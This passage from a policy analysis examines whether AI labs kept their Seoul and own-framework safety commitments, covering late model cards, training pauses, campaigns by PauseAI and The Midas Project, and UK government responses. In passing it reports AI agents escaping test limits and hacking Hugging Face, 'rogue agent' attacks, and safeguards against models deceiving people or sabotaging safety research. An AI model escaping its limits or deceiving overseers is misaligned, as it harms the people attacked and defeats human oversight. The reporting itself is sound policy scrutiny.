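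In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who followed the policy closely thought Anthropic had simply broken its word. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. Mowshowitz also asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not. Gallagher cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that a frontier company's investors and computing suppliers would not tolerate a commitment that hurt returns.

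The critics have the stronger argument about the promise itself. Competitors were already racing in 2023, and a promise to stop is only worth making if it holds when stopping is hard. Anthropic's reply about safety deserves more weight than critics tend to give it, since pausing alone might achieve little. But that was also a reason to make the original promise conditional on what other developers did.

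### OpenAI's clause about rivals

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

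The reasoning is that a second dangerous model adds less danger once the first is on sale. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's product, OpenAI protects few people by refusing to sell a similar one. The clause's conditions also make it narrower than its critics sometimes suggest.

But OpenAI itself decides whether all of these conditions are met. If several companies adopted similar clauses, one developer's reckless release could allow them all to loosen their limits while truthfully saying that they were following their frameworks. Gallagher expects rules that companies write for themselves to converge on the weakest, and this clause formally permits that.

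### Whether the Seoul text allows the changes

The Seoul clause on change requires a company that alters its approach to say so publicly and give its reasons. Anthropic complied by publishing its new policy with an explanation on the day it took effect. It also keeps a public list of every version, with marked-up comparisons for many, though not for version 3.0. It had made four more revisions by July 2026. OpenAI's clause was also public from the start and includes a promise to announce any use of it. xAI did worse on this duty, because it let its May deadline pass without comment.

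It is less clear whether the clause covers the substance of Anthropic's change. The sentence in AGORA's copy opens with "Given the evolving state of the science in this area", which suggests that the drafters had better tests and safeguards in mind. Anthropic's stated reasons were competition and weak regulation, which are not scientific discoveries and were already apparent when the company signed in May 2024. Karnofsky's point about pressure on the people who interpret the tests comes closer to fitting the clause, because it concerns how well this kind of rule works in practice.

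Anthropic could reply that the opening words explain why the clause exists and do not limit the reasons a company may give. That is a fair reading of the grammar, but the two governments can hardly have thought they were announcing that.

Anthropic never withdrew from the Seoul commitments, and the promise in paragraph IV to hold back an uncontrollable model makes no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic is therefore still party to a public promise that it has told the press it will not keep in its own policy. The policy change probably complied with the duty to be open but departed from paragraph IV.

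OpenAI's clause is easier to defend. The footnote on thresholds allows for "other relevant risk factors", which could include the availability of a rival's dangerous model. OpenAI would then be applying a threshold that had always depended on circumstances. This defence holds only if OpenAI uses the clause as written. If it released a model that raised the overall risk of severe harm because a competitor had done so first, it would breach both its own framework and paragraph IV.

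### Pauses in training in 2026

At least one developer seems to have slowed down because of its safety framework. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

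OpenAI gave two reasons for pausing training. The first was a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) called the incident a hack. The second was preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework requires safeguards during development for any model at that threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

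OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no monetary figure. Many training and testing jobs involving Astra remained suspended until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. It had also told the White House that it would delay the release, and Axios thought this might be the first time a leading laboratory had slowed one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability. The delay was temporary, and OpenAI has since released models under the Astra name.

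It is uncertain how much of this the framework caused. Because OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level, it applied its strictest security to the model and began monitoring all use of it with tools, which it had previously required only for training and tests. But OpenAI had begun shutting down risky research jobs immediately after the Hugging Face incident, and a company whose systems have just been involved in a hack has good reason to stop and repair them under any policy. OpenAI did not say that the framework had required the two-week pause. It said that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework, which it planned to revise.

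Two weeks later, Anthropic became the second leading laboratory to disclose a temporary halt to some of its advanced training, amid concern about AI agents carrying out attacks on their own. Nolan (2026) reported this on 2 September in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Because Anthropic had removed its promise to pause six months earlier, the halt makes the framework's role even harder to isolate.

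## Other models released without the promised reports or tests

Like Google, other signatories released major models without safety reports at launch. xAI took about six weeks to publish safety results for Grok 4, roughly twice as long as Google took for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI planned no report on GPT-4.1. The table compares five releases that drew complaints.

| Model and release date | Promise at issue | What was missing | Company's explanation | Length of the gap |
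|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), 25 March 2025 | Public reporting (White House and Seoul) | A model card | The release was experimental | 22 days |
| Llama 4 (Meta), April 2025 | Public reporting (White House and Seoul) | Detail in the model card | Fortune reports none | No delay alleged |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI), 14 April 2025 | Public reporting (White House and Seoul) | Any safety report | It was "not a frontier model" | No report planned |
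| Grok 4 (xAI), July 2025 | Public reporting (Seoul only) | A model card | No reply to Fortune | About six weeks |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update (Google), 12 February 2026 | Google's own safety framework | Safety results for the updated model | The evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro still applied | 7 days |

These cases are known because a journalist or watchdog noticed them, and reports published on time get little coverage, so the cases can't show how often companies comply. To calculate a rate, someone would have to decide which models count as frontier, then list every such model the 20 signatories have released and the date of each report. Critics also pay most attention to a few American companies, and some less prominent signatories might do no better under the same scrutiny.

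### Early access for the British government

The earliest complaint, about testing, predates the Seoul commitments. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Rishi Sunak announced that leading AI companies and governments would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". In April 2024 Politico reported that this was mostly not happening. According to a summary of the report in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, only Google DeepMind had shared its models with AISI before deployment, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not.

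Whether the three companies broke a promise depends on what they had agreed to, and official descriptions of the agreement differ. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, told MPs that Britain had secured a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing", according to a UK Parliament transcript. In its *Fourth progress report*, the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) wrote only that the companies had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations". A company that gave AISI a model the week after its launch would have broken the agreement as Donelan described it, but not as AISI did.

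The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was also cautious. In its May 2024 report, as quoted by Computer Weekly, the committee wrote that the refusals would undermine AISI's mission "if true", and called the Bletchley deal a "reported agreement". In its press release, reproduced by Wired-Gov, it dropped the word "reported" and described a refusal as contravening "the agreement".

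AISI had begun pre-deployment testing, according to *Third progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, a summary by the trade association techUK. That fits Politico's account if Google was the only company taking part.

OpenAI and Anthropic made firmer arrangements with the US government. On 29 August 2024, ten months after Bletchley, they agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to major new models, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024). Google, Microsoft and xAI made testing agreements with the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI also gave private outside assessors both early versions and launch candidates of its GPT-5 Thinking model, according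 to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

Outsiders still cannot check what AISI receives. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in October 2025 that AISI had tested over 30 models since November 2023, according to Parallel Parliament, but that total does not show how many tests came before release. Parallel Parliament also records that Narayan refused in January 2026 to discuss individual models, which left unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access as Google. Past cooperation is a poor guide to later access. Google was the only company reported to have given early access in April 2024, but a year later it gave AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public had it.

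### Llama 4 and GPT-4.1

Meta and OpenAI both released models within three weeks of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and critics objected to how little either company disclosed.

The case against Meta is the weakest in the table. Meta published a model card for Llama 4, which Nolan described as about as short and limited in detail as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A short card can satisfy the loosely worded Seoul commitment on public reporting. Meta had also made the White House commitments, which call for more, but Nolan does not list what Meta left out, so the article is better evidence of thin reporting than of a broken commitment.

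OpenAI published no system card when it released GPT-4.1. A spokesperson, Shaokyi Amdo, told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", according to an extract on the news site AllSides (2025). Nolan reports that OpenAI argued that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini outperformed GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

This is the best defence any company offered in these cases, because both sets of promises exempt less advanced models. OpenAI later added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT*, but neither exemption depends on how many people use a model.

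The defence is not conclusive, though. OpenAI also advertised that GPT-4.1 beat some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. The Seoul definition of frontier AI does not specify whether a model must match the most advanced ones overall or in a single field. A model that was outstanding only at programming could still be a serious hacking risk.

### Grok 4

xAI could hardly have argued that Grok 4 was behind the frontier, since it credited the model with "new state-of-the-art performance". Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, noted on 10 July 2025 that it had come without a model card. A week later, xAI had not answered Fortune's questions about whether a card existed or would appear, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

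Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and asked whether the results would have shown a need for extra safeguards.

xAI later reported in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on 20 August, that the model's biology capabilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines". The consumer version scored 71% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, compared with 22% for human experts. Because of Grok 4's strength in biology and chemistry, xAI had added filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons. The company cautioned that high scores on these tests measure knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and do not necessarily mean a higher risk.

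xAI did not say in the card when it had added the filters. It described its safeguards "as of this writing" and tested the versions then available to customers, so the card does not show how well protected the model was in July. xAI had changed Grok 4's standing instructions at least once since the launch, after finding that the model looked up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. Those instructions were also its main safeguard against deception. A report that comes six weeks late may therefore describe a rather different product from the one people first used.

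The August card was xAI's first for any model, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, although the company had signed the Seoul commitments 15 months earlier. Its record then improved with the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) in September and the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November, both of which describe safety tests done before release.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think

In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer before answering. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*. Google published benchmark scores for the update but no safety results, although it had given the previous generation of Deep Think its own model card.

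In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any. Gallagher reports that a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. When the group followed up, the spokesperson said that Google had run additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

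The first of these answers was wrong. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* called the model the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the new Deep Think. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google corrected its statement but still maintained that the capability gain did not technically trigger the framework's requirements. He called both this position and the delay "unacceptable".

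The safety results were mostly reassuring when they came. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported a full evaluation, focused on Deep Think mode, in which the model reached none of the levels Google considers dangerous. Deep Think mode made the model no better at hacking, but it made gains on AI research tasks. In one task, it cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, half the time of the human reference solution.

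A company can only find out whether a general improvement has brought dangerous abilities by testing for them, even if the improvement shows up in a seemingly harmless skill such as solving abstract puzzles. Google evidently agreed, since it ran a full evaluation. It wrote in the card that it had done this "following FSF protocols" (those of its Frontier Safety Framework), which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the framework did not require new tests. The card gives no dates for the tests, so it is unclear whether Google had completed them by 12 February.

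### How the explanations use undefined words

The companies gave three explanations for these gaps, and each depends on something that the commitments, as copied by AGORA, do not define.

Google's "experimental" label for Gemini 2.5 Pro depends on the meaning of "deploying", and OpenAI's defence of GPT-4.1 depends on the meaning of "most advanced models". The second phrase could mean the best models on sale, the best that any laboratory has built, or the best from the company in question. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with its own models. For a company that trails its rivals, the choice of meaning decides whether it has any duties at all. The definition also gives no date for the comparison, and a model at the frontier in March may have fallen behind by the summer. Nothing in the text prevents a company from calling a release experimental, delaying the report, and later arguing that the model is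 no longer advanced enough to need one.

Google's reliance on an earlier evaluation for Deep Think raises the question of when an updated model counts as a new one. Paragraph I requires companies to assess a model before deploying "that model or system", which suggests that results for its predecessor are not enough. But no company could repeat every test after every small change, so some threshold is necessary. Google tests at fixed intervals and whenever it detects a significant jump in capability. This is sensible, but Google decides which jumps are significant. Outsiders may not know which model a product runs on, and in this case Google's own spokesperson misidentified it.

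Companies and their critics also disagree about the wording of the companies' own frameworks, so better definitions in the Seoul text would not settle every dispute. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, with a safety report, and rated the model "High" for hacking ability. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project argued that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not seem to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misinterpreted the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

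According to Gallagher, OpenAI interprets the wording as requiring the safeguards only if the model can also work on its own over long periods, which OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. OpenAI's report at least gave critics something specific to dispute, whereas critics of Grok 4 in July 2025 could only ask which tests xAI had run.

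## How campaigners and journalists used the pledges

No court or regulator enforces the Seoul commitments, so outsiders can do little more than ask questions about them. But a company can't easily dismiss a question about a promise it has signed. Instead of only arguing that Google ought to publish its safety tests, a critic can quote what the company promised two governments and ask whether it has done it.

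Campaigners and journalists used the pledges to press companies to explain their conduct. A group documents a gap between a company's promise and its conduct, a reporter asks the company to explain it, and politicians publicly support the complaint. Any reply puts new facts on the record, and the reporter notes if the company doesn't respond. Signing had earned companies good publicity, which campaigners could threaten to take away. In a press release carried by Journal of Cyber Policy, Jimmy Pham of The Midas Project argued that companies should not be "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" that they fail to keep.

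Questioning companies works better for some promises than for others. In paragraph VIII, companies promise to explain how outsiders take part in their testing, so a refusal to answer a reporter's email on the subject is some evidence of a breach. A reporter can't establish by email whether a company finished its own tests before a release.

### The Midas Project's grades

The Midas Project graded all 16 original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. It publicised the results on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline for safety frameworks, and named Mistral AI, Meta and xAI among the companies that had fallen short. It also criticised companies that had published on time, including OpenAI and Microsoft, for vague risk thresholds. But it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons and deceptive models.

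The Seoul text did not assign anyone to count frameworks, so The Midas Project's tracker filled a gap. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for digital technology, uses the tracker to report that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly complied and six had fallen short. That summary is more favorable than the tracker itself, in which The Midas Project gave no company more than a B- and found weaknesses in every company's thresholds.

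The publicity had little visible effect on the companies with the worst records. The six original signatories that had published no framework by the deadline still had none in December 2025. Four have their headquarters outside the United States, where a press release from San Francisco probably has less influence, and some could say they build no frontier models. xAI replaced its draft in August 2025, but by then TechCrunch had also reported that the company had missed a deadline it set for itself.

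### The press in April 2025

Reporters were pressing Google over Gemini 2.5 Pro well before any campaign group organised a campaign about it. On 3 April TechCrunch published Google's explanation that the release was "experimental". Six days later, in Fortune, Nolan and Kahn compared Google's conduct with the promises made at the White House and at Seoul, and with a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 countries drew up in October 2023. The G7 code also commits companies to report publicly on their systems' capabilities and limitations.

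Fortune reporters Nolan and Kahn asked Google whether it had given the model to the British or American testing institutes. Google did not answer, and they wrote that its silence put it "potentially in violation" of paragraph VIII. PauseAI later took up their argument as its main charge and cited their article as evidence, but changed "potentially" to "explicitly".

They also quoted experts who criticised the company by name. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told them that nobody would bring a car or plane to market and look into its safety later. Kevin Bankston said lawmakers would have to "develop and enforce clear transparency requirements" if companies kept falling short. When the model card appeared, Fortune went back to Bankston, who called it part of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency".

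### From a protest to Parliament

PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023, wants to halt the development of frontier AI until developers can show it is safe. Its British branch compiled the press reports into a timeline, *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, which ends with the accusations against Google. The group said it wanted to hold Google accountable to maintain the legitimacy of the AI summits and to make it easier to pass regulation later.

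On 30 June 2025, PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's offices in King's Cross, London, and staged a mock trial of the company. Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, in the Islington Tribune, reports that the organiser, Ella Hughes, said Google needed reminding that the public was watching, even if politicians were letting the matter drop. PauseAI had expected more than 100 people and called the protest its biggest yet. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on a later march, put attendance at the June protest at "just a few dozen".

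PauseAI at first overstated what Google had promised. In an early version of its invitation, *The Google DeepMind Protest*, PauseAI called on Google to honour its existing promises and "conduct proper external testing before releasing AI models". The Seoul text requires companies only to consider the results of outside evaluations, as appropriate. In a later version, PauseAI asked instead for "timely and transparent reports". But the stronger claim had already spread. Three days before the protest, Foot's *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* reported the group as saying that companies had agreed to let independent bodies test models before release. Placards and local newspaper reports rarely keep a treaty-like text's qualifications, such as "as appropriate", and Google can fairly object to the omission.

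Google gave the Islington Tribune the same statement before and after the protest. The company said it would "continue to evolve our model testing and reporting" and did not mention the Seoul summit.

On its protest page, *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), PauseAI made the three demands it later repeated in its August letter. It also stated that its ultimate goal was a moratorium on frontier AI development. In the letter, PauseAI asked Google to keep a promise but did not ask for a moratorium. This probably made the letter easier to sign, since a politician could support it without believing that AI development should stop or knowing how models are tested for dangerous abilities.

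Volunteers then emailed their MPs to ask them to sign, according to the letter's page on PauseAI UK's site. Emails from constituents can explain only some of the 63 names, because the 22 signatories in the House of Lords have no constituents. The signatories came from more than ten political parties, by the page's count, but few of them had much influence over the government. Eight of the 14 MPs who signed were from the Green Party or Plaid Cymru, which had four MPs each, and only three were from Labour, the governing party.

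PauseAI extended its dossier for these readers with an introduction to AI and two of its risks, mass unemployment and human extinction. The timeline was almost unchanged from June.

The group gave TIME the letter as an exclusive before publishing it. The magazine's reporter could therefore question Google in advance, and the company's answer appeared alongside the accusation on 29 August. Google's June statement had not mentioned its Seoul commitments, but the company now told TIME that it was keeping them.

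The timing had one drawback for PauseAI. The signatories had agreed to the letter before anyone outside Google and AISI could object that the institute had received the model only after its release. The letter complained only that Google would not say whether AISI had taken part, and Google's admission of the late access was more damaging than most of what the letter said.

### What the questions drew out

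Almost everything the public knows about early outside testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from Google's answers to reporters or from its reports. No official had disclosed that AISI received the model, or when. Google also gave TIME the names of three private testers, which it had left out of the model card and the technical report. Questions from TechCrunch had prompted Google's "experimental" defence, and Fortune had obtained the first statement that Google had tested the model before release.

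Google did not tell reporters what AISI found, how long the institute had the model, or whether Google had completed its tests for dangerous abilities by 25 March, and they could not force it to. Google took almost five months to answer the question about AISI, too late for the answer to affect anyone's decision to use the model.

Press attention was brief each time. The first run of articles on the missing report lasted from late March to the middle of April. The second began with TIME and Fortune on Friday 29 August. There was little new to report by the following Monday, when the regulatory news service MLex summarised the letter in *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025). Reviewers of Gemini 3 still used the episode as a point of comparison in November. The review in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter noted that Google had done better than with Gemini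 2.5 by publishing safety results at release.

PauseAI soon shifted its focus away from the Seoul commitments. At a march through London on 28 February 2026, which drew about 300 people, the group asked the heads of AI companies to support a pause in development. Its press release did not mention the commitments (PauseAI, 2026). However, PauseAI used a similar tactic in the release, citing Demis Hassabis's statement that he would support a pause in principle and calling on other chief executives to match it.

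The Midas Project kept checking companies' promises in 2026, but it based its complaints about Google's Deep Think and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on the companies' own safety frameworks. Those frameworks exist partly because of the Seoul commitments, and they give critics more exact wording to quote.

### The three demands and what followed

The letter's first demand was that Google define deployment to include any public access to a model. Google's April 2026 framework nearly meets this demand. Its new glossary defines "external deployments" as releases to anyone outside Google, including "general purpose releases to the broader public", with a separate category for small, private releases to selected groups. Under these definitions, the March 2025 release of Gemini 2.5 Pro would clearly have been an external deployment, so Google would have had to assess the model for dangerous abilities before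 releasing it. But the definition affects only when Google must test, so the framework would still allow Google to publish the results three weeks late.

Google has not met the second demand, for a timetable of safety reports. It published its report on Gemini 3 Pro on the day of release, but it has not promised to do so every time, and its safety results for the Deep Think update in February 2026 came a week late. Google says in the framework's section on disclosures that it aims to inform government authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but it sets no date for telling the public anything.

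Google partly met the third demand, which was for the names of testers and the dates of their work. It now names testers but still gives no testing dates. It named three testers to TIME in August and named the same three, along with AISI, when it announced Gemini 3 in November. Isaac and Larter named the three again in December. This is the clearest sign that the letter had a lasting effect, because Google had published none of these names for Gemini 2.5 before TIME asked.

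None of this establishes that the campaign changed Google's behaviour, because OpenAI and xAI, which PauseAI had not targeted, also published safety documents for new models. OpenAI published a safety report alongside GPT-5 that August, before the letter appeared. xAI had released Grok 4 without a report in July, but it published model cards for its next two major releases that autumn. Journalists had criticised both companies, so general pressure from the press could explain the trend, but so could the European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose models, which began to apply on 2 August 2025. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro refers to its "systemic risk assessment", and "systemic risk" is the term used in the EU's AI Act.

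Separating these causes would require evidence from inside the company, such as messages showing why staff held a release until its report was ready. Comparing the company with others can't separate them, because journalists, campaigners and legislators were pressing all of the companies at roughly the same time.

### Objections to the campaign

Even some people who follow AI safety closely disliked the choice of Google as the target. Google published more about its safety tests than Meta or xAI did, and it had given AISI early access to models when, according to Politico, its main rivals had not. Its delay was not unusual either. TIME reported that OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days later. Google took just as long to publish its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no parliamentarians wrote to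 OpenAI.

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was also concerned about other companies but had focused on Google because of its proximity. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where protesters can gather outside and its managers have reason to care what British politicians think. Google also had a good reputation to protect. Few people expected much of xAI, which did not answer Fortune's questions about Grok 4, so a letter to xAI would have told the public little and probably drawn no reply.

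This is a sound defence of the campaign's tactics, but it does not make the result fair. If campaigners target the companies most likely to answer, those that respond to criticism will get more of it than those that ignore it. Readers who know the commitments only from headlines may then conclude that Google has the worst record. The Midas Project's comparison of all the signatories avoids this problem, although it drew less attention from politicians.

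Another objection is that the lapse was minor. Google did publish its results, and nobody has shown that the delay harmed anyone. Some critics also argue that the most serious risks come from models that companies use internally before release, so even a report published on release day would come too late. PauseAI concedes on its protest page that "today’s AI models aren’t dangerous enough to cause mass destruction", but replies that companies are forming habits now. If they can ignore a promise while the stakes are low, the group argues, nobody will be able to hold them to one when the stakes are high and competition is fiercer. Lord Browne, one of the letter's signatories, also warned of a "dangerous race" if leading companies treated the commitments as optional.

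The argument about habits is persuasive for promises that a company clearly made, but weaker for the date of a safety report, which the Seoul text does not specify. Campaigns that treat a disputed reading as an obvious breach may do more to make companies wary of vague promises than to get companies to keep them.

The most serious worry is that attacking companies that sign will deter others from signing, since no one can accuse a developer of breaking a voluntary agreement it never joined. Miller's conclusion that "voluntary commitments are just not working" might strengthen this worry, because a company could reasonably suspect that its critics want its promises mainly as evidence for regulation.

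Campaigners can answer that a promise has no value to the public if nobody may criticise it, and that governments and the press give companies credit for signing. They can also ask a company that refuses to sign why it refused. There is no good evidence on how many companies such criticism deters from signing. The last four companies joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025, before the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro began, so their decisions provide no evidence of its effect.

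Companies might also respond by making their promises easier to keep. In February 2026, The Midas Project invoked Google's rule on reassessing updated models in a dispute over Deep Think. Two months later, Google DeepMind added a second condition for reassessment, that Google must also believe the improvement could undermine its reasons for judging the model's risks acceptable. The new wording would have made Google's position on Deep Think easier to defend. The change may have been unrelated to the dispute, and it fits Google's description of the revision as adding "more detail on our risk management process".

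## How the British government and Parliament responded

Britain had co-hosted the Seoul summit and announced the commitments, so MPs asked the British government whether Google had kept them, but ministers did not say. The government had also promised a law on the most powerful models, but it never appeared, and in December 2026 the business secretary argued that such a law could leave Britain worse off. Parliamentary committees have pressed for legislation, but they can only take evidence and make recommendations.

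### Three questions in the summer of 2025

MPs put three written questions to the technology department, one on 24 June 2025, six days before PauseAI's protest in King's Cross, and two on 2 July. They asked whether the technology secretary would discuss with Google its compliance with the Seoul commitments, what assessment he had made of that compliance in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and what he was doing to help ensure that all the signatories kept their promises.

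Feryal Clark, a junior minister in the department, gave almost the same reply each time, evidently from a standard text. In the first answer, *Google* (Clark, 2025), dated 2 July, Clark wrote that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that AISI was in discussions with the major developers about implementing their safety frameworks. The government also welcomed Google's "recently published framework", which prioritised the risk of deception by AI models, and its plans to publish safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough). On 7 July, Clark repeated this word for word in answer to the request for an assessment of Google's compliance. The third answer, archived by Parallel Parliament, leaves out Google but has the same misprint as the other two, "discussions will all major developers".

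The government gave no assessment and did not say whether it had made one. Its praise for Google's framework did not address the critics' complaint, which was about what Google had done with one model. A well-written policy can't settle that, and the framework in force that summer dated from February, before the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

AISI was part of Clark's department, so the department must have known in July that AISI had not tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before its public release. The public learned this almost eight weeks later, when Google told TIME that AISI had received the model only after the release. Journalists had been trying to find out since April.

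Some of this is reasonably excusable. The Seoul text gives Britain no role in judging compliance, and Google's home government is American. Several of the charges against Google depend on disputed readings of the text. A minister who publicly endorsed one of them could have damaged AISI's relations with Google, whose cooperation it needs.

None of this explains why Clark's answer to the third question did not mention the missing safety frameworks. Eight signatories had published no framework by then, almost five months after the deadline. The government could have listed them or written to them without using confidential information or taking a view on what "as appropriate" means.

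### What ministers disclosed about testing

The government was no more forthcoming in January 2026, when Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, refused to discuss which companies besides Google had given AISI early access to their models. According to Parallel Parliament, he replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such matters. He cited commercial and security sensitivities, and said that AISI aimed to publish results where it could.

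By May the government was willing to talk about access. In a Commons exchange recorded by Westminster Brief, a minister praised AISI as "one of the only labs in the world" to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models. The minister gave the example of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Anthropic may have agreed to this disclosure, and "engaged with" could mean less than a full test. But if ministers confirm access when it reflects well on AISI and otherwise cite confidentiality, outsiders can learn very little from their silence about a particular model.

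On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The Cabinet Office expressed no regret about the missing test and said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

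Later that month, the White House asked for the US to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them, "because they're American companies", as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had failed to submit a model to AISI.

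Anthropic probably did not break its Seoul commitments by leaving AISI out. The commitments let a company decide when outside evaluation is appropriate, and Anthropic had given the model to American vetting organisations. The British government would therefore have had little in the text to cite against the company.

### The law that never came

Ministers had once planned to give the voluntary promises legal force. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the planned law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. In January 2025 Keir Starmer's government promised to consult on legislation to address the risks of the next generation of models.

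Starmer left office without introducing such a bill. Ministers had stopped mentioning the plan in their answers well before then. Clark's July 2025 answer to a question about how the government would get signatories to honour their commitments did not mention a law to bind them.

According to a UK Parliament transcript, a government witness told a committee that part of the reasoning was that "static forms of regulation" might not suit a technology that changes this quickly. The government preferred to build expertise in the public sector, particularly through AISI, and to regulate quickly where things went wrong. The concern about static regulation is sensible when applied to writing technical thresholds into a statute, but it is a weaker reason for leaving AISI without a legal right to see a model, since that right would not become obsolete when the models changed.

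### Pressure from Parliament in September 2026

The issue came up again under Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, after OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether the government believed companies' voluntary commitments "remain sufficient in light of this incident" or was considering statutory requirements. She also asked what rules there were for reporting such incidents, and how confident the government was in developers' testing before release.

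The second half of the letter concerned Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. He had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it involving AI. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest.

Onwurah asked for a reply by 18 September. On that day McDonald (2026), the science minister, sent two pages about ARIA and said that the AI minister would answer the safety questions separately. Clifford had already resigned as ARIA's chair, two days after Onwurah's letter, saying that he did not want his new job to distract from the agency's work. Officials had known of his plans since 31 July and in August had agreed safeguards that would have let him stay. Public criticism of the appointment, from Onwurah and others, probably hastened his departure. His resignation could do little to resolve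 the question about voluntary commitments.

Narayan did set out his position to another committee chair, Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who leads the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Byrne had written to him on 16 September about AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He did not promise a bill or rule one out, and he enclosed an article he had written for *The Times*.

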